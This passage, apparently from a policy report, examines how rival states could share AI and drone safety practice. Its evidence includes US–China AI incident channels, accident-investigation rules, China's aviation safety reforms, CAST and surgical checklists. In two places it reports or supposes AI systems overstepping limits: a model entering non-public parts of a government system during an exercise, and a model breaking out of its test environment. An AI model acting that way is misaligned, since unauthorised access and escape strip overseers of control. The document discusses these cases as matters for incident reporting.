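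After a drone accident that harms a rival's citizens, two states could use the timetable without giving foreign representatives access to evidence. The drone's owner would confirm within a day that the drone was its own, provide a short factual account within 30 days, and later state whether the fault could recur and whether the fleet had resumed flying. Bushuyev gave NASA similar information about Soyuz 15. The other state could learn that the drone had stopped flying near its ships, and check this by radar, without being told why the classifier failed.

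### What China withheld about flight 5735

A crash in China shows how much these procedures depend on the government that runs them. On March 21, 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from cruising height into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation under Annex 13. American investigators took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft, and they helped recover data in Washington from the damaged flight recorders.

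China followed the annex at first, completing a preliminary report in 30 days and publishing a summary. The summary found nothing wrong with the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance or the weather, but did not explain the dive. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into the dive. Chinese officials issued brief statements on the first two anniversaries without giving a cause, and none on the third. In 2025 China's aviation regulator refused a request to release the findings, saying that disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

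Other countries also publish accident reports late or not at all. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 214 accidents from 2018 to 2022 and found final reports for fewer than half. Flight 5735 is unusual because the Chinese government cited security as its reason for withholding findings about an ordinary passenger flight. Both China and the United States would have a much stronger security argument for withholding findings about a drone.

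The case is weaker evidence on whether Annex 13 prevents accidents in China, because the regulator may have passed lessons to Chinese airlines privately, and an investigation does not have to be public to improve safety. An unpublished report, however, gives a neighbour seeking reassurance no way to judge whether anyone found the fault. Under Annex 13, foreign participation can also give another government information that the public never receives. Accredited representatives may not release what they learn without the consent of the country leading the investigation, so American investigators could help read the recorders while China decided what to publish.

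### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

States began negotiating over warnings to each other in 2026. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported during the Beijing summit in May that the United States and China would draw up a protocol of best practices. The protocol was meant to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, so it was mainly about misuse.

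In September, just before Xi Jinping visited Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. CNN had published its account of the cargo ship two days before the talks that Huxiu describes. Huxiu suggests that CNN's report prompted the agreement, but its evidence is the order of the dates, and neither government has linked the two.

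After the summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China kept the term AI. China scheduled the next exchange for November, and the White House said it would take place by then. ABC News reported that the two countries had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

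The dialogue and its incident channel therefore concern advanced AI in general. The separate military memorandum seems, from its description, better suited to a warning about a drone. The public statements do not cover how the two would work together, or which one an officer should use when a military system built on a commercial model fails.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's text of the speech, adds that the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Bessent also cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits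 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Exchanging "best practices" for testing could mean sharing procedures, techniques, or both. The American side might explain that a developer must test a model before release and that someone outside the product team must read the results. It might also describe the techniques testers use to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, which Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier to share. Bessent did not distinguish between the two in his speech. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

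The testing exchange is also better documented on the American side. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the same speech in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which mentioned the dialogue but not the exchange of testing practices or the alert channel. China's official summary of the September summit did not list testing either.

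The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said in the interview that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A rule for any military decision would cover the patrol drone's attack on one truck, but a rule for major actions might not.

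The cargo ship episode also shows that a rule requiring human involvement may do little to prevent mistakes. People were involved at every stage, since they requested the analysis, believed it and began the operation. The boarding stopped because one of them checked the evidence. A useful process would specify who must check an AI system's analysis before aircraft take off, and what they must check it against.

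The expert exchange promised for November was separate from the leaders' meeting. On November 24, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had taken place.

### What a warning has to contain

Most of the rules for the incident channel remain unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify the channel's staff, define a reportable incident or specify what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Huxiu also raises the question of who decides whether an incident is serious, and says that China does not want the United States to set the definition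 alone.

Chinese commentary has gone into more detail about what to negotiate. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) calls for China and the United States to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens when a state fails to report. It also proposes a common scale of risk, starting with what counts as a serious loss of control. These are nearly all matters of process, and the two governments could settle them without discussing a particular model.

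Recent events show why the reporting threshold is hard to define. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though it reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would presumably have expected to be notified. The event would probably not have met a threshold of "serious harm", but it would have met one of "unauthorised entry into a foreign government's system". The cargo ship incident would have met neither, unless the agreement covered military operations triggered by a model's error.

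The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar drafting problem in 1971, when they agreed on measures to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The duty to notify depends on how the incident might look from abroad. The agreement does not require the owner to explain how the weapon works or what went wrong.

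A 1986 nuclear convention has a fuller list of what a notice should contain. Sweden had detected radiation from the Chernobyl disaster before Moscow announced the accident, and governments then agreed to notify countries that a radioactive release might reach. The notice covers the accident's time, place and nature, the facility involved, the cause if known, how the accident may develop, and protective measures. A military version could omit the cause and keep most of the other items.

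Suppose the patrol drone loses its radio link and drifts towards a foreign frigate. Its owner could send this much:

| Field | Invented entry | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | Uncrewed aircraft no longer responds to commands | That the flight is not deliberate, if the recipient believes it |
| Position and course | Forty kilometres west of the frigate, heading east | Little, since its radar probably shows the same |
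| Weapons | Two missiles, not armed for release | What this drone carries on patrol |
| Likely next event | Fuel runs out in about fifty minutes | Something about its endurance |
| What the owner is doing | Trying a backup link; will call again in ten minutes | That a backup link exists |
| What the owner requests | Keep clear; shoot it down if it comes within five kilometres | Nothing about the design |

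The blank warning form contains only process, but every line of a completed warning except the request is a finding about a real system. The completed warning loses much of its sensitivity within hours, because by then the drone has landed, crashed or been shot down. The cause of the incident would stay useful to an enemy for much longer, and the frigate's captain does not need to know it.

Warnings about advanced models could reveal more. A developer that reports that a model has broken out of its test environment also reveals that it has such a model, that its controls have failed and that its staff are busy dealing with the problem. The rival's intelligence service could try to steal the model while they are occupied. The developer might therefore delay the warning until it had secured its systems, although the other government most needs to hear from it before then. It might help to require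 immediate notice when the model has reached the other country's systems and allow later notice when it has not.

The timing of a warning also reveals information. If a drone crosses a boundary at noon and the warning arrives at 12:50, the rival learns roughly how long the owner takes to notice a lost drone and get permission to report it. If both sides have agreed to report malfunctions within an hour, a captain who hears nothing after two hours has more reason to think the flight was intentional. A channel that nobody staffs overnight could therefore make a crisis worse than it would be with no channel.

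Existing military channels can fail when political leaders do not allow officers to use them. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks with the United States, including those on maritime safety, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A telephone line existed on both occasions. Two states can share a staffing rota and a script for answering calls, but these do not ensure that a political leader will let an officer answer.

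The sender may also be lying. A government could test a rival's defences with a drone and then report a malfunction, and the warning would look the same as a real one. Lonergan treats the 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures because they have no means of enforcement or verification. One warning proves very little, but a government that reports a malfunction every time a drone approaches the same radar station will soon lose credibility.

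### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement for military systems that would deal more directly with such encounters. Based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, it would set expectations for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces and give states a regular way to discuss what went wrong.

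The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement in response to years of close and sometimes dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required both navies to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Ships could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other, and aircraft could not simulate attacks on ships. Each side generally had to give mariners three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger them. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés. Delegations also met each year to review how the agreement was working.

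The navies could do all this without revealing how their equipment worked. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the negotiators left captains to judge what distance was safe. Serious incidents became less frequent afterwards, though better relations in the early 1970s probably account for some of the decline. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The annual meetings continued through most of the crises of the 1980s, partly because naval officers ran them and kept them out of public view.

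Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, aiming a weapon at a passing ship was reportable whether or not anyone fired. Two states could apply the same principle to uncrewed craft by listing a few reportable acts, such as locking a targeting radar onto a foreign ship, crossing an agreed line, or failing to answer a radio call. Such an agreement could cover a drone that points its targeting radar at a frigate and then flies home, which MIL-STD-882E would probably not count as an accident.

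Some rules in the 1972 agreement fit drones poorly because they relied on trained captains who could see the other ship, interpret a signal and decide how close was too close. A drone needs that judgement in its software, so "keep a safe distance" would have to become a specific number. A rival that knew the number would know exactly how close its ships could get before the drone turned away, and could use them to herd it off its patrol. States could reduce the problem by agreeing on a minimum distance for encounters and letting each side secretly program a larger one.

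Reports after an encounter would be easier to exchange than most military findings, because both sides were there. If one state's drone approaches another's frigate, the frigate's crew already knows when the drone appeared, how close it came and whether the drone's radar locked on. The drone's owner can confirm those facts and say whether it ordered the approach and what it has done to prevent another. It would give away something new only by explaining why the software chose that course.

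## What civil aviation shows about exporting safety practice

Civil aviation is the usual example of countries sharing safety practice successfully, and the best-known case is China's airlines. American regulators and manufacturers helped China go from one of the world's worst air safety records to one of the best. Much of their help concerned rules, inspection and management, so Chinese aviation is a sensible place to look for whether process alone can lower a foreign organisation's accident risk.

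### China's record before and after

Until the late 1980s the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) both ran and regulated the country's airlines. Between 1987 and 1991 it handed daily operations to six separate airlines, and by 1994 there were 40, according to the FAA's historian, Theresa Kraus (2010), in *Celebrating a History of Excellence*. Safety suffered. In March 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported that a Chinese newspaper had blamed the previous year's crashes on slack controls, broken rules, and some airlines letting pilots fly overtime to keep up with 30% growth in passengers. The Wall Street Journal's Andy Pasztor (2007), in *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*, describes pilots who flew into violent storms and programmed autopilots haphazardly. In June 1994 a Russian-built Tupolev crashed minutes after leaving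 Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. The authorities later charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of its autopilot.

The CAAC announced a safety crackdown the following month. In the two years before it, seven crashes killed more than 500 people. In the three years after it, one accident killed 35, as Paul Lewis reported in *Flight International*. Like the run of Long March successes, this comparison starts just after a disaster, which makes the later record look better. Crashes also returned. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 hit a hillside in South Korea, killing 129 people, and in November 2004 a regional jet fell into a frozen lake seconds after take-off, killing 54.

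The longer record is more convincing. By 2007 Boeing calculated that the accident rate of Chinese airlines had fallen roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. ABC News' *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines* found that China had reported no commercial crash with more than five deaths from 2010 until China Eastern flight 5735 in March 2022. The International Air Transport Association's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives airlines in North Asia, which includes China, an average of 0.18 accidents per million flights for 2021 to 2025, compared with a world average of 1.27. Underreporting of minor accidents could explain some of that gap, but a government cannot easily hide the loss of an airliner.

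### The American contribution

American help began well before the crackdown. In 1982 the FAA gave a Chinese delegation a five-week course on how it certifies aircraft as fit to fly. The FAA and the CAAC signed a cooperation agreement in 1986 and later added annexes on airworthiness training, air traffic control and the evaluation of flight simulators. The CAAC remodelled itself on the FAA. In 1997 a joint review found that the CAAC met international standards for overseeing airlines but would need more resources as traffic grew.

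Boeing wanted to help because its executives feared that Chinese crashes would hurt sales. Barely a week after the Xi'an disaster, it began offering free safety-management courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff. It also gave Chinese pilots free simulator time. Boeing and later the FAA helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. Boeing (2000) also describes a joint team with United Airlines and the FAA that helped China develop its corps of check airmen, who test other pilots' skills in a simulator. From 2004, an Aviation Cooperation Program, partly funded by an American trade agency, trained Chinese officials in planning and project management. FAA engineers later went to Shanghai to mentor the Chinese staff certifying a new regional jet, and commented on their test plans.

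The Americans shared their safety practice mostly by talking with Chinese officials, not by handing over documents. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert who worked on the regulations, told Pasztor that the Americans suggested solutions, never a finished plan, and gave Chinese officials time to weigh alternatives and reach their own conclusions. China had taken part in ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, since 1974, so it already had the written international standards when its airliners were crashing in the early 1990s. Afterwards it gained years of conversation with people who knew how to apply them. American export law may well forbid that kind of conversation about a drone.

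The exchange also depended on goodwill. In 2009 the FAA cancelled a management workshop in Beijing because China had not agreed to a new American clause on liability for claims arising from such assistance. Kraus writes that the dispute seemed to put almost 25 years of cooperation at risk.

### What else changed in China

Process was one of several things that improved at about the same time.

| Change | What it supplied |
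|---|---|
| Rewritten aviation regulations | Process |
| A regulator willing to hold up new aircraft and limit new airlines | Process, with the power to enforce it |
| Release of reports on scores of near-accidents | Findings |
| IATA audits of Chinese airlines | Process, and findings about each airline |
| Check airmen | Process and technique |
| Simulators and pilot training | Technique |
| Better air traffic control designs and inspections | Technique and process |
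| New Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas aircraft | Technique built into equipment |

There appears to be no published estimate of how much of the gain came from process. Pasztor credits a combination of official mandates, aggressive enforcement and expert advice. New York University's Marron Institute reasonably interprets the history as showing that an accountable official can make quick progress by copying rules that already work elsewhere.

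The crashes give some support to the idea that better supervision made Chinese airlines safer. Many followed from breaches of rules that every pilot or mechanic already knew, which better supervision can prevent. The aircraft lost in 2002 and 2004 were both Western types, so buying modern equipment was not enough. Fatality rates in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union got worse over roughly the same period, so Chinese airlines were probably not just sharing in a worldwide improvement. However, none of this shows how much of the improvement came from supervision and how much from training. A check airman can fail a weak pilot under a rule copied from the FAA, but the airline still needs a simulator and a good instructor to make the pilot better.

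Enforcement seems to have mattered at least as much as the content of the rules. At crucial points the CAAC threatened to halt deliveries of new aircraft until airlines took a multiyear safety plan seriously. When Yang Yuanyuan took over the agency after the 2002 crashes, the leadership warned that failure would bring another shake-up. Yang was a veteran pilot who flew China's president. On a rough demonstration flight to a mountain airport in 2007, Yang looked anxious to take the controls but did not, because the agency allowed only specially trained pilots to land there. Even the head of the agency followed its rule in practice, whereas under decoupling the rule would have existed only on paper.

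### The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In 1997 government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

Robert Matthews of the FAA explained how CAST worked in a 2007 article for the Flight Safety Foundation. CAST first studied controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. One team laid out the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes, identified what went wrong at each step and scored 106 possible remedies. A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and quick enough, and reduced the list to eight projects. CAST repeated the process for other kinds of accident. Senior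 officials from each member organisation sat on CAST's executive committee and could commit their organisations to act.

By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects, and it estimated that they had reduced risk by 73%. Analysts modeled this figure by weighting past accidents by severity and estimating how far each project would have reduced the risk of each one. The measured fall in the fatal accident rate was somewhat smaller, at about 65% over the decade according to Arkansas Online (2007). The rate went from one in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, although those rounded figures imply a drop nearer 60%. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an 83% fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, and credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with CAST's work.

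Nobody seems to have published how much of these gains came from equipment and how much from procedures, but equipment clearly had a large share. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground ahead and alert the crew in time to climb. CAST's final report on them, *SE001*, found no controlled flight into terrain by any US-registered aircraft that had such a system. The Flight Safety Foundation examined 38 such crashes and found that only three of the aircraft had a working system. All three systems had given at least 30 seconds' warning. The American business aviation association NBAA (2026) credits the technology with a 98% drop in these incidents among airlines over two decades.

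Those three crashes also show that warning equipment helps only if pilots respond to it. In a later article, NBAA (2026) calls crew response the main limitation of current systems and recommends a clear policy on what pilots should do when an alert sounds. False alarms are part of the problem. Confidential reports from airlines showed that pilots had begun to distrust the warnings because some seemed wrong or overcautious. Analysts used shared flight data to find what was triggering the unnecessary alerts, and CAST introduced two measures that reduced them. The improvement needed a process (the reporting scheme), a finding (the pattern of false alarms) and a technique (the method of tracing them).

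CAST's work on turbulence relied less on new equipment and consisted largely of advice on avoiding rough air, better weather information, pilot training and changes to cabin procedures. Matthews judged that these projects appeared to have reduced turbulence accidents, although they had been under way for only about four years. But much of what aviation calls "procedures" would count as technique in a military exchange. For example, telling a crew how to steer around a storm is technique, while requiring an airline to have a storm policy and name someone to maintain it is process.

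CAST's process mainly helped the industry choose which techniques to adopt and get everyone to adopt them. CAST estimated that the measures would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. A rival's drone programme could copy the two-team method from Matthews's article without learning anything about American drones. The teams might conclude that the patrol drone needs a second sensor to confirm its target, but the rival's engineers would then have to build one. If they already know how, the process could lead to a real improvement. By contrast, China committed itself to 27 of CAST's safety measures, so it received American analysts' conclusions as well as their method.

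### Evidence on safety management systems

A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking results and promoting safety. It is the closest aviation equivalent to the package of processes that one military might share with another. The FAA required every scheduled US airline to have one by March 2018, and all 70 did. Most of the fall in fatality risk had happened a decade earlier, so the requirement cannot explain it. Some of the components, such as confidential reporting, may have contributed, because airlines had used them since the late 1990s.

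In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), Matthew Thomas searched for evidence across all industries. Only 37 of 2,009 articles met the criteria. Most concerned injuries to workers, while 14 dealt with rare catastrophic accidents. Only three of the 37 were set in aviation. Eighteen relied on people's own reports of safety, and the only randomised trial did not measure whether safety improved.

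The results for ordinary workplace injuries were fairly encouraging. Two studies, for example, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. Only four studies of catastrophic accidents used objective data, and their findings conflicted. A European study found that audit scores did not predict either injuries or leaks of dangerous substances, and an American one found no real link between everyday safety performance and rare disasters. But a study of British offshore oil and gas found fewer accidents where managers were more committed to safety.

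Thomas still concluded that these systems appear to reduce accidents, but found no agreement on which components are responsible. A state deciding which processes to share therefore cannot look up whether a hazard log prevents more accidents than an independent reviewer. The review also argues that some practices can be justified without statistics. Parachutes are accepted without a randomised trial, and an organisation that wants to prevent a repeat of an accident plainly has to find out what caused it. This argument is persuasive for accident investigation, but less so for the many other activities that safety management systems have accumulated, which may divert money and attention from the ones that matter.

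The ATSB has since begun another study. According to *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, several recent investigations found significant problems in how airlines set up and used their systems.

### Audit scores and accident rates

ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation and scores each country by the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. The average score reached 68.67% at the end of 2024. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found that compliance with ICAO standards was related to fatalities, as were a country's GDP and population. Spence's earlier thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. These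 results may show that process prevents accidents, but they could also arise because capable governments tend to have good rules, good airports and well-trained pilots all at once.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* tries to show the programme's effect by comparing the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number that would have occurred if the lowest rate of the previous quarter-century had continued. The actual number is far lower, but the comparison includes improvements from any cause, and ICAO itself also credits technology and other factors.

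The breakdown of the scores shows which parts of a safety system governments find easy to adopt. In West and Central Africa, the average score for aviation legislation rose from 68% in 2014 to 83% in 2024, while the score for resolving the safety problems that inspectors find rose only from 29% to 36%. Worldwide the gap is smaller, with 78% for legislation and 57% for resolving problems. A government can copy a law in a few months, but following up on problems takes inspectors with the authority to make airlines fix them.

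IATA runs a separate audit of airlines and lists those that pass on a public register. From 2005 to 2022, registered airlines had 1.40 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.49, according to IATA (2023). In 2025 the figures were 0.98 and 2.55. IATA presents the difference as evidence that its audit improves safety, but many registered airlines would be safer anyway. IATA requires its members to pass, and the audit is the established standard for codeshare agreements, under which airlines sell seats on each other's flights, so it attracts airlines that have the money for it and enough international business to make it worthwhile.

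Unregistered airlines also fly different aircraft. IATA itself says they operate mainly turboprops, while registered airlines operate mostly jets. In 2025 turboprops made about a tenth of the world's flights but had 15 of its 51 accidents. If unregistered airlines had flown all of those turboprop flights, and every airline had the average accident rate for each type of aircraft, the unregistered group would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and the registered group about 1.0. That gap is close to the real one, even though the calculation assumes the audit has no effect.

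That calculation is an upper limit, and aircraft type is only part of the explanation. From 2021 to 2025, turboprops flown by IATA members had 1.16 accidents per million flights, against 3.70 for turboprops worldwide. The members may have been better managed or used better airports. Fatality figures are even less stable. Unregistered airlines had a fatality risk of zero in 2024, lower than that of registered airlines, but far above average in 2025. A fairer test would follow the same airlines for several years before and after they joined the register.

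### What does not carry over to military AI

Much of the American help to China came from Boeing, which sold aircraft there. Chinese and American airlines fly the same Boeing planes, so a lesson from one applies directly to the other, and a crash anywhere can damage the company. The FAA's Aviation Cooperation Program lists greater awareness of American technology and products among its aims. No company sells armed drones to both militaries, and no supplier would lose orders if either side's drones attacked the wrong vehicle.

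Airlines can also lose customers. Even before the 1990s, according to FlightGlobal, they had heard warnings that passengers would turn away if accidents rose along with traffic. Foreign governments add to the pressure. China reformed partly because the FAA was stepping up its assessments of foreign airlines and might have restricted Chinese flights to the United States. Villagers living under a patrol drone's route cannot choose a safer military, and a rival state cannot penalize an unsafe one by withdrawing landing rights. Sailors on foreign ships cannot choose a safer military either, although their government can protest or retaliate.

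An airline can compare the cost of a crash with the cost of preventing one. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) estimated that accidents cost American airlines an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32. A military also loses money when it loses a drone, but a mistaken attack mostly harms other people. Commanders also have to weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of losing a battle, so they may reasonably accept a drone that an aviation regulator would ground.

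The largest difference between civil aviation and the military is that airlines have no enemy who could exploit their safety findings, such as the distance at which a terrain warning sounds. Aviation can therefore share its findings freely. By 2018 the FAA's data-sharing programme covered operators responsible for 99% of US airline flights. Marion Blakey, when she was head of the FAA, said Chinese officials had recognised early that aviation safety was no place for secrets. A military has to keep such findings secret, so a rival would receive much less than Chinese airlines did.

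China's armed forces do not seem to have adopted that openness. ABC News noted in 2022 that the Chinese military had also had fatal crashes, but that few details were available. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the air force ever took up the practices that helped transform the country's airlines.

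## Evidence on process without technique

Chinese airlines received new rules, simulators, instructors and better aircraft at about the same time, so their record cannot show what the rules would have achieved alone. Hospitals and chemical companies offer a closer test, because many adopted a new process while their staff's technical knowledge stayed much the same. In Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), an aircraft caught fire even though the process looked complete on paper.

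### A model of detection and action

A simple model illustrates why the same process might help one organisation much more than another. Its numbers do not come from any study. Suppose a drone programme has N hazards, its engineers detect a share d of them, and the programme acts on a share a of those detected. Then N(1 − d × a) hazards remain.

Detecting hazards depends mostly on technique, such as knowing how to test a classifier in sea mist, while acting on them depends mostly on process, such as giving each hazard an owner and forbidding flights until an officer has signed. Suppose a rival adopts a shared process that raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.8.

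| Share of hazards detected (d) | Hazards remaining before | Hazards remaining after | Fall | Increase in missions that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68% | 36% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 84% | 9% | 10% |

The process removes 32 hazards in every hundred when engineers are good at finding them, and only eight when they are bad at it. If engineers could detect only 20 of the hundred, 80 would remain even if the programme acted on every one they found. The last column is based on the assumption that every remaining hazard adds equally to the chance of an accident on each mission.

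The model treats all hazards as equal, but one that kills a ship's crew matters more than ten that scratch a wing. It also treats detection and action as separate, although each affects the other. A near-miss reporting scheme is a process, but it helps with detection by telling engineers about hazards that operators have noticed. Acting on a hazard often requires technique, because someone has to design the remedy, and a bad remedy can create a new hazard.

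The most serious omission is the effect of false confidence. If the rival's engineers find only 20 of a drone's 100 hazards, a commander who sees all 20 marked closed in the log may conclude that the drone is safe and send it closer to foreign ships. At that detection rate, flying 10% more missions is enough to cancel the benefit of the new process.

### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence that a simple process can save lives comes from surgery. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a 19-item checklist that a surgical team reads aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For most items, someone confirms that the team has done a step, such as checking that it has the right patient or counting the sponges. A few items include medical findings, such as the rule to give antibiotics no more than an hour before the cut.

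*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, half of them rich, by comparing patients before and after each hospital introduced it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across nearly the whole province, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

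| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | 101 Ontario hospitals, before | 101 Ontario hospitals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. In Ontario the fall was small enough to be chance, and complications barely changed.

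All eight hospitals already had the technique, including antibiotics and pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, but their staff used them inconsistently. At one of the poorer hospitals, staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist and 96% with it. Surgical wound infections there fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%. This is the top row of the model, where people know what to do and the process gets them to do it.

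Results at another hospital are harder to explain. Staff there completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also introduced team briefings, which may have helped, but so may any other change at the hospital that year.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but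 this comparison is unreliable because teams may skip the checklist when a patient is in immediate danger.

The eight hospitals also had more help than those in Ontario. Each had a local leader, support from management and a full-time data collector, and before each one began, the researchers told it where its practice was weak. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran their own education or support programmes.

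Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. About 61% of their operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, so few patients were likely to die with or without a checklist. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the four rich hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance, but complications there did fall significantly.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Urbach and colleagues point out that nobody had tested a surgical checklist in a randomised trial, and that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

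Their own result is compatible with a modest benefit, since the range runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not with the near-halving that made the checklist famous. Later results have also varied, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. In one American programme in that review, which trained and coached its surgical teams, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall death rate did not improve.

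Scotland is the strongest counterexample to Ontario. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study of every acute hospital in Scotland, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme.

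A rival that received only a checklist would be in Ontario's position at best. Ontario's hospitals typically had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who recorded whether each team had completed the list, but they did not have the training and feedback that outside researchers gave the first eight hospitals. Most Ontario hospitals used a Canadian version of the list, and only four are known to have used the WHO's, but the version made little difference to the results.

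### Certified management standards

Companies can also adopt a process by getting certified. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, requires a company to write down its procedures, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. It leaves the company to decide how to make its products, and it is not a safety standard.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also much more likely to stay in business and grew faster. A process meant to prevent defects therefore did little for safety and was associated with stronger companies. A state sharing a safety process with a rival would want it to do more for the rival's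 safety and less for its strength.

OHSAS 18001, a standard aimed at safety and since replaced by ISO 45001, did better. It required companies to identify hazards to their workers, assess the risks, assign responsibility and check the results, but it set no target for injuries. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records with American government data on injuries. Workplaces that sought the certificate were already safer than others, but after allowing for this, the paper still found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

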